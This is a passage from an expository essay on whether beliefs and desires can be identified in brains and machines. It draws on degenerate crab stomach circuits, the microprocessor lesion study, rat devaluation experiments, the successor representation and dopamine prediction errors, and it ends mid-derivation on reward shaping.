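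Wu, Kwon and colleagues also run the method in reverse in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), inferring beliefs from behaviour. They simulated an animal that moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. The animal can't see whether a box holds food, and travelling or opening a box takes effort. The researchers assumed that it acts to get the most reward over time, counting food as a gain and effort as a loss, and worked out which beliefs about the boxes would make its movements the best available. The method recovered the beliefs they had built into the simulation. Because they had also built in the goal, this result shows that the arithmetic works, but not that a real animal has a goal of that form.

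Suppose an animal values food at 1 and opening a box at −0.2. If it opens a box one minute after emptying it, and food is all it wants, it must think the chance of a refill is above 20%. If it also values seeing what is inside at 0.15, a chance just above 5% is enough. The same movement is therefore evidence of different beliefs, depending on what the animal wants. The researchers could fit a value for looking along with the other numbers, but only if they thought to include it.

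As with dim light, an experimenter can arrange conditions in which the two goals lead to different actions, for example by letting the animal open a box that never contains food and that the experimenter is about to take away for good. An animal that knew this and wanted only food would have no reason to give anything up to look inside. If it looked anyway, that would be evidence of curiosity, unless it had opened so many boxes that it now did so out of habit. In that case, its planner would explain the look.

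## A crab's stomach circuit and a dissected microchip

Atick could work out what a goldfish's ganglion cells should look like from a goal because his calculation gave a single best answer. Such reasoning is much less informative if very different circuits would achieve the goal equally well. Neuroscientists have closely studied that possibility in a cluster of 26 neurons that controls a crab's stomach.

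Crabs and lobsters have teeth in their stomachs. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* describes how one circuit in a cluster of neurons, the gastric mill circuit, drives the chewing, while another, the pyloric circuit, moves the chewed food along.

The pyloric circuit, which has 13 neurons in crabs, repeats a pattern of three bursts. Pacemaker cells fire a burst on their own, which inhibits the other cells. When the inhibition ends, those cells rebound and fire. The LP neuron fires first because most of the inhibition it receives wears off quickly, and the PY neurons follow because theirs wears off slowly. Then the pacemakers fire again. In lobsters, a full cycle takes about a second and a half.

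### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) suspected that differences in the same neuron between animals, which physiologists often average away as noise, are an essential feature of nervous systems. They built a computer model of the pyloric circuit with three cells (a pacemaker, an LP and a PY) and seven synapses between them, and asked how precisely an animal would have to set each part to get the right rhythm.

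They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero up to a level at which the sending cell practically determines the receiving cell's voltage, for a total of 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mix of ion channels, which gave 150 combinations of cells. Simulating every set of synapse strengths with every combination of cells took several months.

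| Test | Circuits that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (all simulated circuits) | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the natural order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the lobster range on 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 measures included the length of the cycle and of each burst, and the lobster range came from recordings of 99 animals. Most of the circuits that failed had ordinary faults, such as cells that stayed silent or fired without pause, or PY firing before LP.

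The circuits that passed all 15 tests had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the model allowed up to 100. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and for each collected all the others that came within 10% of it on every measure. These groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within them most synapses still varied over the whole range.

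A simulation like this shows which circuits would work, but a lobster might use only a few of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models was the right tool for finding out how animals are built. Measurements on real animals and a newer set of models give some support to Prinz and colleagues. The density of a given ion channel in the same identified neuron varies severalfold from one animal to the next, and *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings confirmed the same rhythm in animals with different structures. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* includes a database of model circuits that all burst in the same order, even though seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the range allowed. It is fairly safe to conclude that lobsters differ in how they produce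 the rhythm, but much less certain that they differ as widely as the models.

Biologists call this degeneracy, which means that structurally different parts produce the same function, unlike redundancy, where the parts are copies of each other. This sense of the word is unrelated to the "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out the general idea in 2001. According to *Multistability and metastability*, their examples ranged from the genetic code to social communication, where people have countless ways to convey one message.

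The number of degenerate circuits depends on how strictly we define "the same function". Of the model circuits, 20% do what a lobster's circuit does by the looser test, and 2.2% do by the stricter one. Studying a lobster's digestion might show which test matters.

### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

The same structure can also do several things, which *Multistability and metastability* calls multifunctionality. In the crab's stomach circuit, this comes from neuromodulators, chemicals that change how strongly synapses act and how readily cells fire without changing the wiring. More than 30 of them act on the pyloric circuit, according to *Tonic 5nM DA Stabilizes Neuronal Output*. A high enough dose of dopamine speeds up the lobster's rhythm, shortens the LP neuron's burst and moves it earlier in the cycle. These effects are reversible.

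Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, gathered recordings from 426 crabs. Some recordings were made after experimenters had changed the temperature or acidity, or had cut the nerve that delivers modulators to the cluster. Cutting the nerve can make the rhythm irregular. The collection includes stretches in which LP skipped cycles or fell silent.

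A modulator can even change which circuit a neuron belongs to. The crab neuron LPG normally fires only in time with the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that when experimenters add a particular peptide and silence the neuron LP, LPG alternates between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and longer ones in time with chewing. However, *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets results in functional overlap* compares three peptides in crabs and points out that some modulators act through the same signalling pathway, and that differences between individuals complicate the idea that each modulator selects its own rhythm.

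Wiring still limits which rhythms a circuit can produce. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated a circuit that moves four legs and switched it from a gallop to a trot by modulation alone. They proved that the circuit can gallop if a symmetrical pair of neurons controls that gait, but not if a single neuron does. With the pair, the switch worked in all 200 versions of the circuit they tested, although the conductances varied up to fivefold.

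It worked because the controller adjusted its commands to each neuron's state. Neurons that behave alike when left alone can respond differently to the same stimulus, so one fixed command would have been unreliable. Degenerate circuits can therefore be called equivalent only under the conditions in which someone has compared them. Two lobsters with the same rhythm at one temperature might have different rhythms in warmer water.

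Multifunctionality gives one structure several functions, but it doesn't support the argument about beliefs and desires. The stomach circuit produces its different rhythms at different times, in different chemical surroundings, whereas Shagrir's gate P has two descriptions at the same moment, with the same voltages on its wires. A scientist who knew which modulators were present in the stomach circuit, and in what amounts, would find only one rhythm. In the argument about decompositions, the scientist already has that information, so the circuit's many rhythms show only that a wiring diagram is an incomplete description.

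Multifunctionality makes it harder to label parts one cell at a time. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, a sensory neuron called ADL responds to a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the chemical, while its electrical connections help to make worms gather. We would have to specify the worm's state to say whether ADL's activity signals something good or bad for the worm. A decomposition of a real brain would probably have to label each cell separately for each state of the animal.

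### Predicting activity from a map

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of this worm's nervous system for about 40 years, but it has been surprisingly hard to interpret. The touch sensors in the worm's tail make 31 synapses onto 11 types of neuron. Only one of those types, which receives four of the synapses, is essential for the worm's escape from a touch.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar published a theory in 2025 of how far a connectome constrains a network's activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises such theoretical work as showing that wiring alone often does not determine activity, because many patterns of activity fit the same wiring diagram, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

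Recording some of a circuit's neurons can reveal what the others are doing. Suppose two cells strongly inhibit each other, both receive a steady input, and the map gives the strength of every connection but not how easily each cell fires. If the first cell fires more easily, it stays on and keeps the second off. If the second does, the reverse happens. The map fits both outcomes, but recording the first cell alone shows which one occurs, because if the first is silent the second must be active. In a larger network, each neuron's activity also reflects its neighbours' activity, so an experimenter needn't record them all.

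Another way to fill the gap is to assume what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model from the wiring of the fly's motion-sensing pathways but left the properties of its neurons and synapses unknown. They adjusted the unknown numbers until the model could detect motion. Its cells then responded much as real ones had in dozens of earlier experiments. They found that this strategy is more likely to succeed if neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains. The wiring greatly narrowed the possible models, but the team also had to assume the circuit's purpose. Everyone agrees that these cells detect motion, but using the same method on a circuit whose purpose is disputed would require taking a side.

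How much precise wiring matters also depends on the question. In a model based on the complete connectome of a fly larva, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that the overall size of the response follows from the number and strength of the cells' connections, while the exact wiring determines how inputs travel through the brain. Researchers have sometimes guessed a circuit's function correctly from the wiring map. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two kinds of fly neuron wired as mirror images of each other, each receiving signals from the cells the other targets. This suggested a toggle switch for information about fly-sized objects, and connections from neurons involved in aggression suggested that the fly's internal state would influence the switch. Experiments later found that aggressive behaviour did depend on the switch.

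If methods like these keep improving, scientists may one day predict what every neuron in a brain will do next. They would then have white-box knowledge of the brain, but they would still lack labels for which activity is belief, desire or planning.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

We can test how well neuroscience's methods recover labels only on a system whose correct labels we already know. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's games console ran on a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of a chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, far more data than anyone has for a brain.

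Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of the chip. Neuroscientists often study what a brain area does by looking at what an animal can't do once the area is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to the chip by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 kept only one or two of the games from starting.

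If the chip had been a brain, a researcher might well have called the last kind Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call that grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Suppose that one game adds 100 and 100 as it starts, while the others never produce a sum above 127. In binary, 200 takes eight digits and 127 takes only seven. Disabling a transistor that produces the eighth digit would stop only the first game, but the transistor is part of an adder, and a fourth game with sums above 127 would need it too.

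Other standard methods did not do much better. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, though the chip has only one physical type. Five transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none had a direct role in setting it. The statistical analysis of which areas influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. It missed that the accumulator also affects the registers.

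Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip isn't a brain. They also think that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat one arithmetic operation instead of starting a game. So the mistake comes partly from the choice of behaviours. A researcher who tested only umbrellas before naming component H in the umbrella circuit would make the same mistake, and tests with windows and puddles would serve the same purpose as testing a fourth game.

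### Where one module ends

Engineers can name every module on the 6502, locate it on the chip and state how its output depends on its input. Nobody can yet do this for a brain, where even the borders between areas are disputed. A natural idea is to have an algorithm look for modules by finding groups of cells with many connections to each other and few to cells outside the group.

One common method gives every possible division a score:

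score = (share of connections that fall inside groups) − γ × (share expected by chance)

The share expected by chance is what we would get if each cell kept its number of connections but had random partners. The researcher has to choose the number γ, called the resolution, and a higher γ leads to smaller groups in the best-scoring division.

In a hypothetical circuit, twelve cells form four triangles, A, B, C and D, each with three internal connections. Two more connections join A to B, two join C to D, one joins B to C and one joins D to A, making 18 in all.

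| Division | Share inside | Share by chance | Score, γ = 0.2 | Score, γ = 0.5 | Score, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Two groups: AB and CD | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.79 | **0.64** | 0.39 |
| Four triangles | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.54 | **0.42** |

Although we know every connection in the network, it has one, two or four modules depending on γ. Researchers often set γ to 1, but only by convention. Some prefer the division that scores highest over a wide range of settings. Here that would be the four triangles, which score highest from about 0.9 up to 4. This is a sensible rule, but it is still one that researchers choose.

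The network does rule out many divisions. At any γ below 4, the method never draws a border through a triangle, and the larger modules are made up of whole smaller ones. So γ determines how many borders the method draws, but only in places the wiring allows.

This choice closely resembles the one we faced with the umbrella agent, about where to draw the border of her reward function. Suppose that her four stored numbers sit in one tight cluster of cells, the addition in a second and the comparison in a third, and that the first two clusters are more closely linked to each other than to the third. At a fine resolution, the stored numbers are a module of their own, which we can read as her reward function. At a coarser resolution, they merge with the addition, and we can read the merged module as her reward function instead. At the coarsest, the whole program is one module, which we can read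 as her planner.

All three readings respect the physical borders. Physical modularity rules out divisions that cut across the clusters, such as one that puts two of her four numbers in her reward function and the other two in her planner. If the three small clusters also stayed distinct over a wide range of settings, we would have a reason to prefer the first reading, provided we accept that the borders of beliefs and desires follow the most durable physical ones. Modularity makes that assumption easier to apply, but it may help less with brains than with chips, because a neuron like LPG can move from one working group to another without any change in its wiring.

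### Two women who want to stay dry

Degeneracy, the fact that many circuits can produce the same rhythm, doesn't imply that any one of those circuits has several correct descriptions. Evidence for that would be more like the many circuits that researchers have found inside one artificial network, each of which accounts for the network's output. Each model lobster has definite synapses, and a scientist who measured them would know which of the 452,516 successful circuits it was. Degeneracy is therefore a reason to look inside, because the rhythm alone doesn't identify the circuit.

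This undermines the hope of listing which physical parts correspond to which mental states. Two women who both want to stay dry may have very different synapses and ion channels, so we can't define the desire by listing them. Nor can we label one woman's brain and then find the same desire in the other's by searching for matching parts. We would have to match parts by what they do and decide how similar their effects must be, just as Prinz and colleagues had to choose between a test that 20% of their circuits passed and one that 2.2% passed. So someone who says that a desire simply *is* a certain physical structure must also say which structural differences don't matter, and the structure itself doesn't determine that.

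Matching modules by what they do works better for some labels than for others. An adder in a processor takes three binary digits, two to be added and one carried over, and outputs the number of 1s among them as a two-digit binary number. If we swap 0 and 1 everywhere, an input with two 1s becomes an input with one, and the output 10 becomes 01, which is still the right count. The same holds for every other input, so the module is an adder whichever voltage we call 1, even though each AND gate inside it becomes an OR gate. The part of the woman's brain that compares her two totals has no such symmetry, so even if we agreed on its borders and on its response to every possible input, we could still disagree about the sign of her preferences.

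## Rats that stop working for a devalued food

If an animal's beliefs and desires are separate causes of what it does, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the other. Psychologists have tried this with rats since about 1980. They change either what a food is worth to the rat or what its actions bring about, and observe how its behaviour changes. The results are the best experimental evidence that an animal's desires and expectations are separate in its brain.

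### A food that makes the rat ill

A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever soon presses it often. The rat may press because it expects the food and wants it. Or the food may have strengthened pressing itself, so that the sight of the lever triggers a press without any expectation of food. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the early principle that animals tend to repeat rewarded actions, requires only this strengthening. As long as the food stays the same, both explanations predict the same behavior.

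In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type free, whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they paired one of the foods with illness so that the rats developed an aversion to it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for a control group it was the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

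No food arrived during the final test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that the lever now brought something nasty. They had to combine what they had learned at the lever with what they had learned elsewhere. The control rats had also been ill, so the difference between the groups cannot be explained by illness making rats sluggish or wary. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

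After very long training, rats often keep pressing for a food they no longer want, and psychologists then call the pressing a habit. Similarly, if the woman who carries her umbrella on driving days came to dislike it and still took it every morning, we would have good reason to attribute her behaviour to habit.

### Pellets for nothing

The matching test for belief changes what the action causes but leaves the food as attractive as before. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses the lever and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with a 5% chance in each second when the rat doesn't press. Pressing is followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer makes a pellet more likely. Balleine lists this procedure, called contingency degradation, among the common tests of goal-directed action in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*.

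Hammond showed in 1980 that rats respond to such changes. But free pellets might simply draw a rat to the food tray, leaving it less time to press the lever. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* describes how later researchers dealt with this by adding a second action. A rat might press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then receive free pellets but no free sugar solution. Trips to the food tray should interfere with both actions equally, so a larger drop in lever pressing must come from what the rat has learned about the lever. The same study found this selective drop in healthy marmosets. Marmosets with damage to either of two areas at the front of the brain had learned to respond for juice normally, but they kept up both actions after one no longer made juice more likely.

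### When an action counts as goal-directed

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the two tests into a criterion. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that it brings about some outcome and a desire for that outcome, and that the belief and desire interact rationally. They made the criterion strict because they worried that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is too hard to refute. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they point out that people can describe even sunflowers turning towards the light in terms of beliefs and desires.

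Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because food has always followed it. The experimenter then arranges for every peck to cancel the food. The pigeon eventually stops pecking, so food follows the signal again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Two critics, Allen and Bekoff, had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food works, because it gets some food anyway. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon resumes pecking *because* not pecking succeeded. A rational animal that believed pecking produced food would have taken that success as a reason not to peck.

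### Damage that affects one test and spares the other

Brain lesions suggest that the two kinds of learning depend on partly different tissue. Much of the evidence concerns the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of a rat's brain, and the striatum, a deeper structure that receives signals from the cortex. Rats whose prelimbic cortex is damaged before training learn to press the lever but don't press less when the food loses its value. Sean Ostlund and Bernard Balleine found in 2005 that the same damage after training does little harm, which suggests that rats need the area to learn what the lever does but not to use that knowledge later. Rats with damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum, towards the middle of the brain, don't cut back on pressing for devalued food, whether the damage comes before or after training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum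 remain sensitive to the food's value even after very long training.

These results separate flexible pressing from habit. To separate belief from desire, we need damage that affects only one of them. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* studied cells that run from the front of the cortex to the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The researchers gave these cells an engineered receptor so that a drug could quieten them. Rats given the drug learned to press normally and responded to changes in what the lever did, but they failed to adjust when the food's value changed. The experiment used only 14 rats. Earlier lesions to the prefrontal cortex produced the reverse pattern, in which rats had trouble learning what their actions led to but could still learn what a food was worth. The two patterns together can't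 be explained just by one task being harder and so suffering first from any damage.

### A matrix of expected visits

The tests don't show that the store of what leads to what contains only beliefs, though it is tempting to call that store "beliefs" and the store of what things are worth "desires".

In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a way of evaluating situations that computer scientists call the successor representation. For each state the animal might be in, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit every other state later on. These numbers form a matrix M. A separate list r holds the immediate reward in each state, and the value of each state is the product of the two:

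V = M r

*Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let T hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The value of a state is its immediate reward, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r

The bracket is M, where I is the matrix that leaves r unchanged. Each entry in T is the chance that the animal chooses an action times the chance that the action leads to the new state, summed over actions. So M depends on the animal's policy as well as its surroundings.

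Consider three states: a chamber, a pellet and a drink of sugar solution. The chamber has a lever that always delivers a pellet and a chain that always delivers the solution. The rat has learned to press the lever on nine visits in ten, and each visit ends with one reward, so we can set γ to 1. The pellet is worth 10 and the solution 5. The chamber's row of M is then [1, 0.9, 0.1], so the chamber is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Now pair the pellets with illness somewhere else, so that their worth falls to 0. The chamber's value drops at once to 0.5, although the rat hasn't been back. We can compare this rat with one that has stored only the chamber's overall value, and with one that works out the best action each time:

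| What the rat stores | Chamber's value before the illness | After the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value itself | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected visits and rewards | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| What each action does, and rewards | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the rat can also stay outside for grain worth 2. The rat that stored only the value still enters the chamber, as if by habit. The rat with the successor representation stays outside, responding to the devaluation without further practice, as a goal-directed animal should. But it should have gone in and pulled the chain for 5. It doesn't, because its matrix is still based on pressing the lever nine times in ten.

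The 0.9 also has more than one interpretation. A rat that always pressed a lever that gave a pellet nine times in ten and sugar solution otherwise would have the same row. In the first rat, the 0.9 is a tendency to press, which belongs to the planner, while in the second it is a belief about how reliable the lever is. A scientist who found only the matrix and the list of rewards could not tell which rat they came from. Other parts of the brain might show the difference, for example if they stored the rat's tendency to press separately.

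Real rats may have something like this matrix. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) showed that such a matrix could explain the lesion results. If the dorsomedial striatum attaches rewards to expected visits while the dorsolateral striatum stores values for the current state alone, damage to the first would leave an animal with habits and damage to the second would leave it flexible. Both regions could use the same learning rule, which corrects values by comparing what the animal gets with what it predicted. But the simplest version of the model fails when a familiar route is blocked, because the animal must walk the route again before its expected visits change. Some early maze experiments suggest that animals can do better, so Russek and colleagues added versions that recompute the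 matrix when the animal makes a choice or update it by replaying memories during rest.

In an old maze experiment, rats explored without food, and those whose explorations always ended at the future food site later learned faster than those that the experimenters removed from anywhere in the maze. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) found a similar difference in simulated agents with a successor representation. The difference arose because the agents' matrices reflected how they had moved around. The maze was the same for all of them, so an animal's internal map can depend on its habits as well as its surroundings.

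### Changed rewards and changed connections in people

In a study published in 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for the successor representation in people. They taught 58 people sequences of three images that each ended in a reward. They then swapped either the rewards at the ends or the connections between the middle and final images, and showed people only the later parts of the sequences. Either change should reverse a person's preference between the two starting images, and someone who reasoned step by step would adjust to both equally well. Someone relying on the successor representation would adjust to swapped rewards, because only r changes, but not to swapped connections, because the starting images' rows of M would be out of date.

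People changed their preferences more after swapped rewards than after swapped connections. They still took some account of the new connections, which a pure successor representation would ignore, so the researchers concluded that people combine this representation with step-by-step reasoning. The result could also mean that people simply learn about rewards more easily than about connections. To test this, a second experiment had people walk through the rooms of a castle, then raised the reward in a room they had learned to avoid. Only a reward changed, but M still reflected the old habit of avoiding that room. People did about as badly as they had with changed connections, which favours the successor representation over the explanation that rewards are easier to learn about.

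That last result has not replicated well. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a similar task with 520 people in a virtual apartment or a virtual bar. The 130 light drinkers in the apartment again adapted to changed rewards far better than to changed connections, but they adapted just as well when the new reward was somewhere they had learned to avoid. Musial and colleagues think these people most likely had a matrix built as if they moved at random, which didn't contain their actual habits. They could not rule out that people reasoned step by step and learned rewards faster than connections.

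People evidently find it easier to update what things are worth than what leads to what, which supports separate stores for the two. It is much less certain whether the store of what leads to what also contains a person's own policy. Musial and colleagues point out that the usual devaluation and contingency tests can't settle this, because both make their changes close to the action and someone with a successor representation passes both.

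### What the illness changed

Interventions let us apply the counterfactual constraint because they show what the animal would have done if one quantity had been different. In the rat, they show that one quantity changes when the animal eats the food and another changes when pressing the lever no longer affects whether food arrives. Each can change without the other, so any division of the rat's brain has to include both. Someone could still call the whole brain a planner with no desires, but that planner would contain a separate part that tracks the food's value.

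To call that part a desire, however, the experimenter must know which manipulations change desires. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, a researcher makes hungry rats thirsty so that they will value sugar solution more. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that learned, while hungry, to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution. When they become thirsty, they don't work harder for the solution until they have drunk it while thirsty. A researcher who left out this step would wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire.

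That drink may teach the rat to want the solution when it is thirsty, or the rat may have wanted to quench its thirst all along and learn that the solution does so. The illness in Adams and Dickinson's experiment can also be described in two ways. The rat may have stopped wanting the pellets, or it may still want to feel well and now believe that pellets make it sick. Either way, it presses the lever less. The food's worth changed quickly, while what the rat had learned about the lever survived. So if we assume with Armstrong that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, the store that holds the food's worth looks like a store of beliefs. Bennett's assumption gives a different answer, because he allowed basic desires to change when something visible, such as a large meal, explains the change.

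*Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends that researchers limit their interpretation to the manipulations they performed. They would report that a rat is sensitive to illness after eating pellets and to being given free pellets, without deciding whether its behaviour as a whole is goal-directed or habitual. This is sensible for laboratory work, but a machine looking after the rat would still have to decide whether to offer it the pellets along with a cure for nausea. The cure solves the problem if the rat only wants to feel well, but if it has come to dislike the pellets themselves, it would rather have something else.

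The tests also don't determine the sign of the stored worths, just as looking inside the umbrella agent's program didn't determine the sign there. If the sign of every stored worth were reversed and the rat's planner picked the lowest, the rat would behave exactly like a normal one in both tests. Heyes and Dickinson exclude this possibility by requiring belief and desire to interact rationally, and they ask how anyone could otherwise tell an irrational desire from a state with no content. Most of us would add that an illness can't plausibly make a food more attractive, but that judgement depends on facts about the rat's body and survival that the stored numbers don't contain.

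## Dopamine neurons and the line between values and learning

Making a rat ill changes how much it values a food, but doesn't show where that value came from. An animal may value some things without any learning, and it comes to value others because of what they lead to. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have thought these two kinds of value might meet in a small population of cells deep in the brain that release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and movement. The activity of these cells seems to combine a reward with a prediction of that reward. Someone looking for values in a brain might therefore draw a line there, with rewards on one side and everything the animal has learned on the other.

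### A light, a lever and a drop of juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used a theory from computer science to explain recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired their burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its resting level at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

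The neurons were also sensitive to timing. If the juice came half a second early or late, they again fired a burst when it arrived. A neuron that only detected juice would have fired every time, so Schultz and colleagues concluded that these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, called the reward prediction error.

As in the successor representation, the value V is the sum of the rewards the animal can expect, discounted by γ. The value of this moment should therefore equal the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. The error is the amount by which the two differ:

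δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

After each error, the animal corrects its estimate of V(current) by some fraction of δ. Suppose juice is worth 1, γ is 1 and the fraction is one half. A tone comes at unpredictable times and juice always follows it, so the moment before the tone keeps a value of about 0.

| Trial | Value of the tone so far | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
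| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error moves from the juice to the tone, as the bursts did in the monkeys. If the juice then does not arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in firing.

According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), this resemblance is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise. But when experimenters artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons, as if the food had been better than expected, the rats did learn about the sound.

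### Where the reward comes from

Learning can set every V in the rule, starting from 0, but it never corrects r. Schultz and colleagues modelled the dopamine neurons as adding two separate inputs, one for the reward itself and one for the change in predicted value. A machine's designer chooses what r rewards, while evolution presumably determined this for animals, so one might look for the source of an animal's values in whatever supplies r.

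Steven Byrnes, who had asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, has since developed a theory of the whole brain along these lines. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn in this way. It contains genetically specified instincts, such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape growing larger overhead, and it sends the learning subsystem its rewards. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status.

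This border has a physical basis, because we can ask whether any given piece of tissue starts out roughly random and changes with experience. Some connections will be hard to classify, but most of the brain should fall clearly on one side. It is much less clear which side a person's values fall on. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. The steering subsystem has no concept of debt, so such a goal must come from drives and learning together.

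In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes likens a brain-like machine to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which a critic stores learned value estimates, an actor stores the policy, and errors in predicting reward train both. An interpreter could therefore look for someone's values in the reward signal, the value estimates or the policy.

For the woman with the umbrella, the reward signal might be a negative one that her brainstem sends when cold rain runs down her neck. She has learned a low value estimate for leaving home under a grey sky without an umbrella, and her policy is to reach into the cupboard for one. Suppose she buys a coat that keeps her completely dry. The umbrella no longer prevents any negative reward, but her estimates may take a few weeks to adjust, and she may keep reaching into the cupboard for even longer. In the first week, whether she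 wants her umbrella depends on whether we call the reward signal, the estimates or the policy her values.

The choice can also determine whether an animal is getting what it wants. Schultz and colleagues mention rats that press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode, often choosing this over food and sex. If a rat's values are the rewards its steering subsystem would normally send, the rat isn't getting what it wants, because the electrode produces a burst of dopamine without any of the things that normally cause one. But if its values are whatever has the highest learned estimates, the rat is getting what it wants.

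### The same errors from different rewards

If we settle on the reward signal, we still have to find out what the rewards are. The dopamine neurons don't determine this, even if the prediction error account is exactly right.

Choose any number Φ for each state the animal can be in, and call it the potential of that state. Add to every reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, and subtract the potential from every value:

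r′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

V′ = V − Φ

The new error is then

δ′ = r′ + γV′(next) − V′(current)
= r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current) + γV(next) − γΦ(next) − V(current) + Φ(current)
= r + γV(next) − V(current)
= δ

Every potential cancels, so the two sets of rewards and values produce the same error at every moment, whatever numbers we chose.

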